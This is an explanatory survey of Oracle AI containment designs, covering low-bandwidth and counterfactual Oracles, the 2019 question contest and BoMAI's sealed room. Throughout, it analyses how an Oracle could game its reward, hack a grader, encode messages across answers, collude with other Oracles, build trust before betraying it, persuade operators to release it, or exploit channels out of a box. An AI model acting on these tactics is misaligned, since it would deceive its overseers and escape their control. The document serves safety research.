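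The list limits the damage from any one answer, since the Oracle can do no worse than choose the worst entry. Designers could therefore ask whether they would accept the consequences of every entry. For a list of 32 ordinary companies, they probably would. In *Contest*, however, Armstrong imagines choosing among a million AI safety projects. An answer from a list that long carries about 20 bits, and the worst entry might be very bad.

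### The reward defines the question

The low-bandwidth Oracle does not need a question in words. The list shows which answers are available, and the reward determines which of them is best. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, L is a list of companies and the implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The Oracle names a company, the operators act on the advice, and at the end of the week the Oracle receives

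R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company, counting the best performer as 1. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. With five companies, the possible rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

This reward does not quite match the question. Suppose one company has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first and a 60 per cent chance of finishing last, while another is certain to finish second. Naming the volatile company gives an average reward of 0.4, and naming the steady one gives 0.75. The Oracle would name the steady company, which has no chance of finishing first, because the formula rewards a good average rank. Operators who want the most likely winner should set the reward to 1 for naming the company that finishes first and 0 for naming any other.

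The operators can state the reward rule along with the list, but Armstrong and O'Rourke think that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle could work out what the operators want without being told. The operators could then use standards that they can apply but can't write down ("We'll know it when we see it"). But the reward would then depend on their impressions, which an answer can influence.

### Answers that make themselves right

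Because people read the answer before the outcome is known, the Oracle can again gain from a self-confirming prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on the answer, such as which of ten towns will have the most rain tomorrow. They also accept "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer affects the outcome but not which answer is best.

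To define the term, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list, which stands for the Oracle giving no output. A reward is top answer preserving if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′) | o = o′),

where argmax means the answer o′ in L that makes the expression largest. On the left, the Oracle stays silent and each possible answer receives the score it would have earned in that silent world. On the right, each answer receives the score it would earn if the Oracle actually gave it. When the two sides agree, a low-bandwidth Oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

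Suppose three shares will rise by 10, 4 and 3 per cent if the Oracle stays silent, and investors who hear a recommendation push the chosen share up by a further 2 percentage points. The Oracle earns the full reward of 1 for naming the strongest share, but only 0.5 for naming either of the others, because the extra 2 points lift that share only to second place. The question therefore passes the test, even though the recommendation changes the price.

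If a recommendation adds 8 percentage points instead, even the weakest share rises by 11 per cent when the Oracle names it, more than the strongest share's 10 per cent. All three answers then earn the full reward, so the Oracle has no reason to name the share that would have done best without a recommendation. If prices were less certain, the Oracle would tend to favour the share whose price buyers could raise most reliably.

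A question about whether the whole market will rise or fall can fail in the same way, whichever answer the Oracle gives. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) gives the example of a prediction market on whether a particular person will find a partner. A high probability suggests that the person is desirable, which may help them find one.

Whether a question passes thus depends partly on the Oracle's reputation. Investors may ignore an unknown Oracle's first recommendation, but after a year of correct ones they may follow its advice closely enough to decide the outcome. The operators could not detect this change from the record of correct answers, since self-confirming answers also turn out right. They could instead occasionally withhold a recommendation from investors and check whether the chosen share still did best.

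### Comparing the Oracle's choice with a random one

Some useful questions have no answer that anyone can look up afterwards. If a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed and funds only the one the Oracle names, it may not be able to tell later whether the choice was good, because it has no other project to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its own choice turned out. The assessment of the two projects can be entirely subjective.

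Armstrong repeated the idea in *Contest* with a simpler reward. The Oracle names team A, the funder chooses team B at random, and after a year the Oracle earns its reward if the judges think A did better. Team B gives the judges a baseline that accounts for circumstances affecting every team, such as a general breakthrough in the field. Including team B costs the funder a second grant, although the money still supports a real project.

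The comparison is only as reliable as its judges. If they trust the Oracle and know which team it chose, they may favour that team's work, making the choice self-confirming. Hiding the choice from the judges would help prevent this, but it would not help if the Oracle chose the team that was best at impressing judges, since that team would win the comparison anyway.

### Why the reward must stop after each answer

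A series of answers may be harmful even if each item on the list is harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward for this Oracle too, and it must receive its reward for one answer before it answers another question.

Without this condition, an Oracle limited to yes and no could in principle send any message. Five yes/no answers can encode any of 32 symbols, enough for the alphabet and some punctuation, so 500 answers could spell out a message of 100 characters. One objection is that operators would not ask an Oracle whether the first bit of a secret message is 1, or read its past answers as a code. A careless or malicious operator might ask for a program one bit at a time, but sensible operators would not.

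Answers can also be combined in more ordinary ways. An engineer who settles 500 choices in a machine's design by asking yes/no questions has let the Oracle pick one of 2⁵⁰⁰ designs. Each answer may look reasonable while the finished machine contains a flaw that nobody notices. An Oracle that values later rewards could also answer correctly for years, earn its operators' trust, and then use that trust when an important decision came up.

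*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the Oracle after each run, which makes some long-term plans harder. But the paper also warns that a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question. Even without its memory, a reset Oracle might infer its earlier answers from the current question and continue the plan. Resetting does not change which rewards the Oracle values, so the operators also need the reward to stop.

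### Two halves of one message

The same danger arises when several Oracles each answer one question. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which take ten bits to distinguish. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The designers have vetted the 32 messages in L, the list each Oracle chooses from, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs in L × L that the two answers can form. Some of those pairs may be unsafe even if every message in L is safe on its own.

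Whether the Oracles would exploit this depends on when the operators can grade them. If the answer is the code to a lock, for example, the operators can quickly test the full code but can't test its first half alone. They have to read both halves before they can reward either Oracle. If the two halves together form a message that leads the operators to release the Oracles, both Oracles gain more than they would from a correct code, so each has a reason to contribute its part. They might manage this without communicating if each could predict what the other would write.

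Ten yes/no questions can single out one of 1,024 possible answers. If the operators can verify each answer before asking the next question, they can reward the Oracle, shut it down and start a fresh one. An Oracle that has already received its reward gains nothing from how the operators later combine its answer with others. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for this design break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

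Settling each answer before asking for the next can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 joint messages is dangerous and that the correct answers are effectively random. Two Oracles that are graded together can always produce that message. If the operators settle the first five-bit answer before asking for the second, the first Oracle answers correctly, and its answer has a 1 in 32 chance of being the first half of the dangerous message, which the second Oracle could then complete. With ten yes/no questions, the first nine correct answers would all have to match, which has a 1 in 512 chance. This remaining risk arises only if the person who grades the last answer has already seen the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure combines the answers after the last Oracle has shut down, so a separate grader could remove this risk.

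Verifying each answer before asking the next question can cause long delays. Operators who can verify a yes/no answer immediately hardly need an Oracle, since they can answer the question themselves. The Oracle helps most when they have to act before the outcome is known, as with a grant or an investment, but then they have to wait to verify its answer. Ten questions that each take a year to settle would take ten years if asked one at a time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing only a random sample of answers, selected after the Oracle has given them. This would show how often the Oracle is right, but most answers would still be unverified when the operators asked the next question.

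Short lists also weaken another precaution in that paper, which is to put the same question to several different Oracles that can't communicate. The idea is that a lie succeeds only if all the Oracles happen to tell the same one. With 1,024 possible answers, two Oracles that chose wrong answers at random would agree about once in a thousand attempts. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two lying Oracles would always agree.

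### Four Oracles on one self-confirming problem

In June 2019 Armstrong published a simulation that compares simplified versions of the low-bandwidth and counterfactual Oracles with two other designs. At each turn, an Oracle outputs a forecast x between −5 and 5, and then an outcome y occurs. The Oracle's loss, the penalty it tries to minimise, is the squared error (x − y)². The forecast affects the outcome, which has an average value of

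- f(x) = 2x + 2 when x is at most −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is at least 1.

A forecast x is self-confirming on average when f(x) = x, which happens at the fixed points −2 and 4. If someone keeps adjusting the forecast towards the outcomes it produces, a forecast near 4 moves towards 4, because a forecast of 3 leads to an average outcome of about 4.3 and a forecast of 5 to about 2.7. A forecast near −2 moves away from −2, because −3 leads to −4 and −1 leads to 0.

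The outcome also varies randomly around its average. The standard deviation is 0 for forecasts up to −2.5, then 1 for forecasts up to 1, and equal to x above that. The expected loss is therefore

(x − f(x))² + g(x)²,

where g(x) is the standard deviation. This comes to 1 at the fixed point −2 and 16 at the fixed point 4. The lowest honest loss is 0.25, at −2.5, where the forecast is always wrong by 0.5 but the outcome is completely predictable.

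Armstrong made one exception, setting the loss to zero in a tiny interval around 2.5, where the formulas would otherwise give about 8.9. The zero loss represents an output that hacks the system or tricks a person into recording a perfect score.

The deluded Oracle ignores its own influence. It starts with a random forecast and then outputs the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It settled at 4 in 69.3 per cent of the runs and got stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the rest. The split makes sense because forecasts move away from −2 in both directions, and 70 per cent of the possible starting points lie above −2.

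Runs that ended at 4 had a loss of 16, and runs that ended at −5 had a loss of 9. In both cases, the loss had been lower early in training. An Oracle that ignores its influence on the world still has that influence. Here, as the Oracle adjusted its forecasts to past outcomes, it moved the world into a region where it forecast badly.

Armstrong limited the low-bandwidth Oracle's forecasts to the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 turns trying them in rotation and then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs and −3 in 49.7 per cent. Both have an expected loss of 1, so its choice depended on chance differences in the trial period. When the forecast is −2, the outcome varies but averages −2, whereas a forecast of −3 always produces an outcome of −4.

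This Oracle could not give the cheating output, 2.5, because its list contained only whole numbers. If 2.5 had been one of the 11 values, the Oracle would have chosen it. If Armstrong had drawn 11 values at random from a grid with steps of 0.1, the chance of including 2.5 would have been about 11 per cent. A shorter list is less likely to include a rare dangerous output, but somebody still has to check the list for one.

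The list did not stop the Oracle from steering the outcome. Outcomes of −2 and −4 might affect people very differently, but the Oracle's reward is the same for both. Heitzig objects to this kind of choice when the answers are self-confirming. The forecast of −3 is not self-confirming, but the Oracle chose it because it makes the outcome predictable. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that influencing the world towards predictability can be very dangerous even when no forecast is self-confirming.

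The high-bandwidth Oracle followed the same procedure with 101 values, from −5.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. It found the best honest forecast, −2.5, but it also found 2.5, and after the trial period it output only 2.5. In this simulation, it had to output 2.5 during the trial period to discover that this answer worked. If 2.5 had stood for a real escape, the Oracle would have escaped the first time it gave that answer, so designers have to remove such answers before training starts.

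**The counterfactual Oracle** had a one-in-ten chance of an erasure at each turn, which replaced the public forecast with 0 whatever the Oracle had written. Like the deluded Oracle, it averaged outcomes, but only those that followed erasures. A public forecast of 0 produces an average outcome of 1, so its estimate quickly settled at 1. The cheating output of 2.5 did not help, because it works only if it is the public forecast.

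The table shows what happens on average when people see each Oracle's final forecast. The figures follow from Armstrong's formulas.

| Oracle | Final forecast | Average outcome after publication | Expected squared error after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded, 69.3% of runs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Deluded, 30.7% of runs | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 50.3% of runs | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Low-bandwidth, 49.7% of runs | −3 | −4 | 1 |
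| High-bandwidth | 2.5 (the cheat) | recorded as a match | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Armstrong reported that the counterfactual Oracle's loss fell to 0, but this figure omits the outcome's variance, so it is not comparable with the low-bandwidth Oracle's loss of 1. He simplified the counterfactual loss to (x − 1)², which measures how far the forecast is from the average outcome after an erasure. The outcome varies around that average with a variance of 1, which no forecast can remove. With the variance included, the loss is (x − 1)² + 1, so even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 1.

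Publishing the estimate also changes the outcome, as it did for the 26 companies, though Armstrong did not work out by how much. A public forecast of 1 raises the average outcome to 2. The expected squared error is then 2, twice that of the low-bandwidth Oracle. The low-bandwidth Oracle is more accurate by this measure, but it achieves this by moving the average outcome from 1, its value when the public forecast is 0, to −2 or −4. The counterfactual Oracle moves the average only to 2, and its reward gave it no reason to move the average.

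## The 2019 contest for useful questions

Both designs restrict what operators can ask. On 31 July 2019, in *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that were safe to ask under these restrictions and still worth asking. Readers had until the end of August to post entries as comments. The forum's *Oracle AI* page shows 154 comments for the post.

### Rules and prizes

Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to a counterfactual Oracle and $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth one. The remaining $300 was for other entries, mainly interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After reading the first entries, he added that each one had to specify the length of the episode and how the outcome is calculated. The Oracle runs once per episode and must receive its reward before the episode ends, so someone must be able to calculate the reward by then. Entrants who wanted to use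 several Oracles on one problem had to justify it.

This requirement ruled out some of the biggest questions. One reader wanted to ask why humans have seen no sign of alien life, and another wanted to ask whether safe superintelligent AI is possible. A low-bandwidth Oracle could answer either question by choosing from a short list of answers, but nobody could tell at the end of the episode whether it had chosen correctly.

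Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to AI safety forums, won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries. Armstrong said the best suggestions used the Oracle to "automate or hasten difficult human work" by having it report what people would have achieved. Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with a reader called William_S.

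Of the remaining $300, a reader called cousin_it received $150 for finding a flaw in Oracles whose forecasts overlap in time. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano received $50 each, Hubinger for an entry and Christiano for criticising it. Two other readers got $25 each. Two thirds of this money went to people who had found problems. Wei Dai had recommended something similar for future contests in a comment on Armstrong's reminder, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019).

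### Predicting work that people have yet to do

One of Wei Dai's entries asks a counterfactual Oracle to predict the best posts from some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. Suppose the period is a month and the operators want ten posts. Usually there is no erasure, and the operators can read at the start of the month what researchers would have taken the whole month to write. After an erasure, nobody sees the prediction and the forum continues as normal. At the end of the month, the grader takes the ten posts with the most votes and uses a machine-learning model to measure how closely the predicted posts resemble them.

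The answer describes a world in which nobody read it, but that matters little here because a sound argument is still sound after people read it. The operators can use good posts even if the prediction doesn't come true.

Wei Dai pointed out that the Oracle might write text that attacks the similarity model. Another reader asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of the month's posts to manipulate people, since an accurate Oracle would reproduce those posts. Wei Dai suggested predicting one research team's private forum instead.

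In cousin_it's entry, the operators commit to waiting a week if an erasure occurs, then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves, based on what happened in that week. The Oracle predicts this message, and the grader compares the prediction with what the operators wrote. Usually no erasure occurs, and the operators read the prediction a week before they would have written the message. It might contain scientific results or the location of a disaster.

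The Oracle can include only what it can foresee. cousin_it's examples included lottery numbers, but if even a very capable Oracle can't predict the draw, the message will contain a wrong guess. Wei Dai noted, when discussing a similar entry about predicting newspapers, that a disaster severe enough to destroy the grader would leave nothing to score the forecast. The Oracle therefore has no reason to predict such disasters, and its failure to warn of one could give a false sense of security. The flaw that earned cousin_it $150 is that a hostile AI in the future could send messages back if operators relay such messages from one week to the next.

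### A predicted committee

Another of Wei Dai's entries asks the Oracle what a committee of humans would recommend doing next, and a machine then carries out the recommendation. After an erasure, the committee meets, and the grader compares the committee's decision with the Oracle's prediction. The system acts as the committee would, but without waiting for it to meet.

The committee can also recommend further questions. It might ask what would happen if the next action were X, for each of several candidate actions, and then ask which one it would choose after seeing the predicted consequences. If an erasure occurs on one of these questions, people have to carry out X and record what happens. With 100 candidate actions and an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of having to carry out at least one is 63 per cent. The committee should therefore ask only about actions it is willing to see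 carried out.

Wei Dai compared this entry with cousin_it's, in which a person reads the message and decides what to do. Removing that person makes the system faster but also removes the last chance to notice a bad prediction. Without that person, the system is closer to a freely acting AI than to an Oracle.

### Answering with the Oracle's help

Hubinger's entry applies an idea called iterated amplification, in which a person with AI assistance answers harder questions than either could answer alone, and an AI learns to imitate the combination. The operators ask a question Q. If its answer is erased, a person answers Q and may consult the Oracle on subquestions, each with its own chance of erasure. An automated system, such as a language model, then measures the distance between the person's answer and the hidden one. The Oracle's loss is

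L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where M(Q) is the Oracle's answer, H(Q | M) is the answer of a person who can consult the Oracle, and d is the distance.

If each question takes a person an hour and leads to five subquestions, each of which leads to five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 questions in all. A good prediction of the top answer could therefore reflect 31 hours of human work. After an erasure, the person does only one of those hours, because the Oracle answers the subquestions. If each question has a 1 per cent chance of erasure, further erasures add about three minutes on average.

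The drawback of not using a single draw for all the questions is that people read some of the Oracle's answers while another is waiting for its grade. Wei Dai worried that the Oracle would answer subquestions in ways that made the main answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that this should not happen if the Oracle cares only about its reward for the current question, and that an Oracle that cared about more than that would cause trouble anyway.

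Hubinger considered rewarding the Oracle only when every subquestion was erased too. Wei Dai objected that people would then have to do all the work themselves. With ten levels of subquestions below the first question, the example would need about 12 million hours.

Another reader described how an Oracle could defeat the grading by making every answer an argument that persuades its reader to repeat it word for word. A person who read this argument in reply to a subquestion would then give it as their own answer, which would match the hidden prediction perfectly. Hubinger himself wrote that the proposal "doesn't actually work", because nothing guarantees that a trained Oracle would pursue this objective.

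### Choosing where to look

The winning low-bandwidth entries use the Oracle to direct human attention. In William_S's entry, people start with a plan for building a safe AI and list possible lines of criticism. The Oracle picks one and the people pick another at random, as in Armstrong's funding comparison. They spend a fixed period exploring both and reward the Oracle if its choice proves more useful. A line of criticism that exposes a fatal flaw counts as very useful.

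An Oracle that picks one of 64 lines of criticism gives a six-bit answer. People wrote every line, so the worst answer wastes some time and perhaps leaves a flaw undiscovered. The weak point is the judging. In a discussion of a similar entry, a reader warned that the Oracle would maximise apparent rather than actual insight, and Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until someone could measure actual insight.

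The question in Wei Dai's winning entry is where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The Oracle names a location on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement. Investigators search that place, and if they find enough evidence, they search the people implicated more thoroughly. They reward the Oracle according to how serious the crime is.

The Oracle is meant to choose from a short list, but this proposal's list would be too long for anyone to vet one by one. Dividing the Earth's land into squares ten metres wide, with 16 places to look in each, gives about 24 trillion possible answers, or 44 bits. The designers would have to argue that the Oracle can safely name any place to search. That seems plausible for the operators' safety, but less so for the safety of the people who live there. Wei Dai described the result as "a minimally intrusive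 police state".

### What the commitment costs

In all the counterfactual entries, people commit to doing some work themselves if an erasure occurs, and the Oracle predicts what they would produce. In the forum entry, they would have done the work anyway, so grading requires no extra research. The other entries require people to set time aside for the work.

If a task takes one person a 40-hour week and the erasure rate is 1 per cent, each question requires an average of 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, of human work. Out of 100 questions, the operators can expect about 99 immediate answers and one week of work. At an erasure rate of 10 per cent, the average rises to four hours per question.

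Training the Oracle takes much more work. Each graded answer takes a week, so 1,000 of them would take one person about 20 years. Lowering the erasure rate spreads this work over more questions but does not reduce it. Using tasks that people have already done would help, provided that the Oracle has not seen the results.

The operators also have to keep their commitment. The Oracle predicts what they would actually do after an erasure, which may be less than they promised. If they would give up after an afternoon, it predicts an afternoon's work, and they read that in the other 99 cases. Readers of *Contest* suggested "erasure insurance", which would pay out after an erasure. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, a fair premium for a $1 million project would be $10,000 per question. In return, the operators could usually read what the project would have produced, if the Oracle could predict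 it.

No commitment removes the limit that episode length puts on questions. One entrant wanted to know what they would think about a problem after ten years of working on it, but grading that answer would take ten years. The method also reproduces the limits of the people it predicts. An Oracle that predicts an expert's essay gives the operators an essay no better than the expert would write, though much sooner.

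### Why text is harder to grade than numbers

A grader that compares two numbers is simple enough to test thoroughly. There are only 1,000 possible three-digit forecasts, so the designers could try them all.

A grader that compares essays has to determine whether different words express the same ideas, so it is usually a trained model, which will misjudge some texts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of these were wrongly graded as close matches, there would be 10³⁹⁰⁰ of them, and a capable Oracle has a reason to look for one. If it found one, people would read the same kind of text in the episodes without an erasure. That text might be obvious nonsense or worthless research that looks good.

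Wei Dai's fallback was a simpler measure of similarity. A program that counts shared words has fewer hidden weaknesses, but it would give a high score to a list of words that researchers often use. Even with an honest grader, a vague text that touches on two topics may score better than a good post on one if the forum's best post is equally likely to be about either. Free text has no obvious equivalent of a proper scoring rule to prevent this.

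Several entrants proposed questions whose answers could be scored without comparing prose. One asked the counterfactual Oracle to forecast questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that already scores predictions. Others asked for mathematical proofs in a form that a program can check, so that no human work is needed after an erasure. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a similarity model, though one entrant recommended using several in case one had a bug. A valid proof may still be unsafe to read. Armstrong remarked that he could easily hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. A counterfactual Oracle should have no incentive to do this, but the checker would not detect such a message.

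### Advice from a source that may be hostile

All of these entries work only if the design has removed the Oracle's reason to mislead. Miller and colleagues proposed their chess experiment to test how people might cope if it has not. They wanted to begin with four AIs: an opponent, a player who receives advice, a friendly adviser and a hostile one. The player and the advisers would learn by playing many games together, while the opponent would train separately, with no information about the advisers. Humans could later take the player's place. The player would choose a move before receiving advice, then either keep it or switch to a suggested one, to show whether the advice had any influence.

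A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good and turn out badly later. The friendly adviser has a problem too, because the best move may look strange to a human, and the hostile adviser can copy anything the friendly one says to win trust.

Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a game about doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. In each of two rounds, an adviser who knows what is behind every door suggests one, and the player then opens a door. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first, but a hostile one won't, because no later deception could make up for giving the player so much. Finding the great prize therefore shows the player that the adviser is friendly.

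The game changes if there is also a trap that works only on the second door and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser may then give away the great prize to earn trust for the second suggestion. If both kinds of adviser would name the great prize first, the player learns nothing about the adviser from finding it. With 1,000 doors, prizes worth 100 and 10, and a trap that takes away 1,000, the player should then follow the second suggestion rather than pick a door at random only if the adviser is at least 98.9 per cent likely to be friendly. Similarly, an Oracle's record of good answers is weak evidence of its intentions if one later answer could gain it much more than it lost by giving the earlier ones.

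### Tests of the proposal

A small amount of trusted advice can be very valuable. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess program chooses a few moves for a weaker one. One well-timed move raised the weaker program's average score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5) from 0.51 to 0.66, or to 0.71 with a better method of choosing the moment. Two moves raised it to 0.822. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so each intervention carries about five bits, plus whatever information its timing adds. But the weaker program could not reject the chosen moves, so a hostile adviser with the same power could presumably make it lose with a single move.

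*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported a test with human advisers. A player called Alex faced a computer opponent while three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. Alex knew that two of them were lying but not which two. Miller and colleagues had suggested a similar variant, in which most of the advice comes from hostile sources.

Alex won, but thought one of the liars was 70 per cent likely to be the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice to build trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the computer lost too quickly. At one point the liar invented a risk of losing the queen to steer Alex away from a move that the honest adviser recommended. Later analysis showed that the risk was real, so the lie had helped Alex. Alex had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, avoided positions that looked risky, and found it easier to recognise a good move than to think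 of one.

Zane organised only one more game. The player was a beginner who was short of time and did not realise that there were two liars. He followed a liar's advice over the honest adviser's protests and captured a rook, then lost his queen and the game. The liars did better when the gap in skill was wider, though two games are weak evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites more systematic evidence from Engels and colleagues, who studied four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the stronger system improved. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, which gives some support to another of Miller and colleagues' suggestions, that the two advisers argue in front of the player.

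*Under the Influence* (2026) sets up a version in which both participants are language models. One navigates websites, merges computer code or shops online, while the other has access to the best solution and sends suggestions. The adviser has hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. Miller and colleagues wanted advisers to learn deception through play instead, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

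Research on ordinary AI advice shows that people lose accuracy by trusting it at the wrong times. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered questions, saw advice from a language model that was right half the time, and answered again. Their final answers were 46.1 per cent correct. If they had chosen the correct answer whenever only they or only the model had it, they would have scored 62.1 per cent. A hostile Oracle's mistakes would be planned to mislead its users, whereas this model's were not.

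*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts judging art with professionals judging skin conditions. When the AI's advice was misleading, accuracy fell from 51 to 34 per cent in the art task and from 51 to 44 per cent in dermatology. The professionals resisted bad advice better but also made less use of good advice. In the art task, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

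## Boxed myopic AI: an operator sealed in until the episode ends

Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs limit either which answers earn a reward or which answers the Oracle can give. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead restricted the operator, in a design they named BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The operator sits in a sealed room with the AI and can talk with it freely, but the episode ends before the door opens. Their 2021 paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specified the AI's starting beliefs more fully and added two variants.

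### Inside the room

An episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, the AI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The AI chooses its texts to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode and ignores later ones. If the operator presses the button to open the door, it opens only after the computer has ended the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

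Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a helpful conversation earns a reward of 0.8 per step. If the AI persuades the operator after 40 steps to go out and release it, it loses the remaining 60 steps and the 48 in reward they would have earned. It gains nothing, because anything the operator does outside comes after the last reward. Unlike an Oracle that shuts down before anyone reads its answer, BoMAI still has a reason to answer well, because the operator reads its answers and rewards them immediately.

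Because the operator is sealed in until the episode ends, they can ask for a research proposal, raise objections and read the replies in full. The AI also gets feedback in every episode, whereas a counterfactual Oracle gets it only when its answer is erased. However, the operator has to judge each answer without leaving the room. They can check a proof there but cannot find out a share's price in three months.

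Cohen posted an early draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) on a forum and paid $365 in prizes for eight comments on it. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI has a reason to keep the operator in the room. If the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, a truthful "yes" would make the operator leave, and the AI would lose the rest of its reward. The discussion led to a remedy of giving the AI one reward for the whole episode instead of one per step.

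Even an AI that cared only about the current episode would be unsafe without a secure room. If it could send a signal through the walls, it might recruit someone to break in and type perfect rewards before the episode ended. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They considered the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's and thought a large company could afford the design.

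The case for the room rests on a list of the ways information can travel: matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. One reader of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that a superintelligent AI might understand physics better than its designers. Cohen thought other channels were very unlikely and said he would shut the system down if anyone discovered one. He admitted that if the AI discovered one first, people outside would not know what to look for.

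### How the AI learns and plans

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models. A world-model, written ν, is a program that takes the conversation so far and the AI's next text and gives probabilities for the operator's next reply and reward. Each model has a starting weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After a history h, the AI updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′),

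where P(h | ν) is the probability that model ν gave to the operator's replies and rewards, and the sum runs over all the models. If two models start level and one gives each episode's events twice the probability that the other does, it has 1,024 times the weight after ten episodes.

Each episode then runs as follows.

1. The AI finds the world-model with the highest current weight.
2. It estimates how much it would learn if a human mentor chose its texts for this episode. The mentor is a different person from the operator.
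3. It hands the episode to the mentor with probability p = min{1, η · IG}. IG is the expected information gain, which measures how far the AI expects its beliefs about the world and the mentor to shift. The designers choose the constant η.
4. Otherwise, it follows the plan that earns the highest expected total reward for this episode according to the world-model from step 1.
5. It updates its weights.

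Learning systems usually explore by trying unfamiliar actions themselves. Cohen explained on the forum that a system that explored thoroughly in this way would eventually test whether killing everyone raised its reward. With a mentor, the AI tries only what a person chooses to try.

### What the AI learns to do

The performance results assume that the AI's collection includes a correct model of its environment, μ, and a correct description of the mentor's behaviour, πʰ, both with a starting weight above zero. They also assume that the AI's initial uncertainty, Ent(w), is finite. Including every computable world and every computable mentor would meet the first assumption if the real ones are computable.

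Cohen and colleagues then prove that exploration shrinks:

E[Σ pᵢ²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) · w(μ)),

where pᵢ is the probability of calling the mentor in episode i. The mentor takes over with probability p, so the AI expects to learn at least p · IG from an episode. Since p is at most η · IG, this is at least p²/η. The AI has only a finite amount to learn, so these terms must have a finite sum.

The bound may still be enormous. If the correct world-model started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, dividing by it would multiply the bound by about 10³⁰¹. The theorem also limits the sum of the squared probabilities, not the sum of the probabilities themselves, so the AI may never stop calling the mentor. If p fell as 1/i, for example, the mentor would lead about seven of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million. In 2019, the team wrote that, with probability 1, p essentially falls faster than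 1/√i. In the 2021 version, they claim this only for the average of p over possible runs.

They also prove that the AI's predictions become accurate, both for episodes that the mentor leads and for those in which it follows its own plan. It follows that

lim inf (Vᴮ − Vʰ) ≥ 0,

where Vᴮ and Vʰ are the expected rewards per episode for BoMAI and for the mentor. For any margin, however small, the AI falls behind the mentor by more than that margin only finitely many times. Cohen and colleagues expected it to do far better than a human, because it would draw every available conclusion from its observations, but they did not prove this.

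### Unambitious in fact and in belief

Cohen and colleagues call an AI unambitious if affecting the outside world in any particular way wouldn't help it earn reward in the current episode. The definition doesn't cover what the AI might do to the operator. Cohen's draft had called the system "benign", but Wei Dai objected that a benign AI would not hack its operator's mind to get a perfect score. The discussion settled on "unambitious".

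The sealed room makes outside events useless to the AI, but the AI plans with a world-model, so its world-model has to reflect this too. The papers call a world-model "benign" if its reward tracks some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. An AI that plans with a benign model is unambitious.

A world-model can predict accurately without being benign. Suppose the operator types a reward of 0.7 and the computer stores it in memory. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number the memory holds a year later. If nobody ever tampers with the memory, both models fit every observation equally well, so if the stored-number model starts with twice the weight of the typed-number model, it still has twice the weight after a million episodes.

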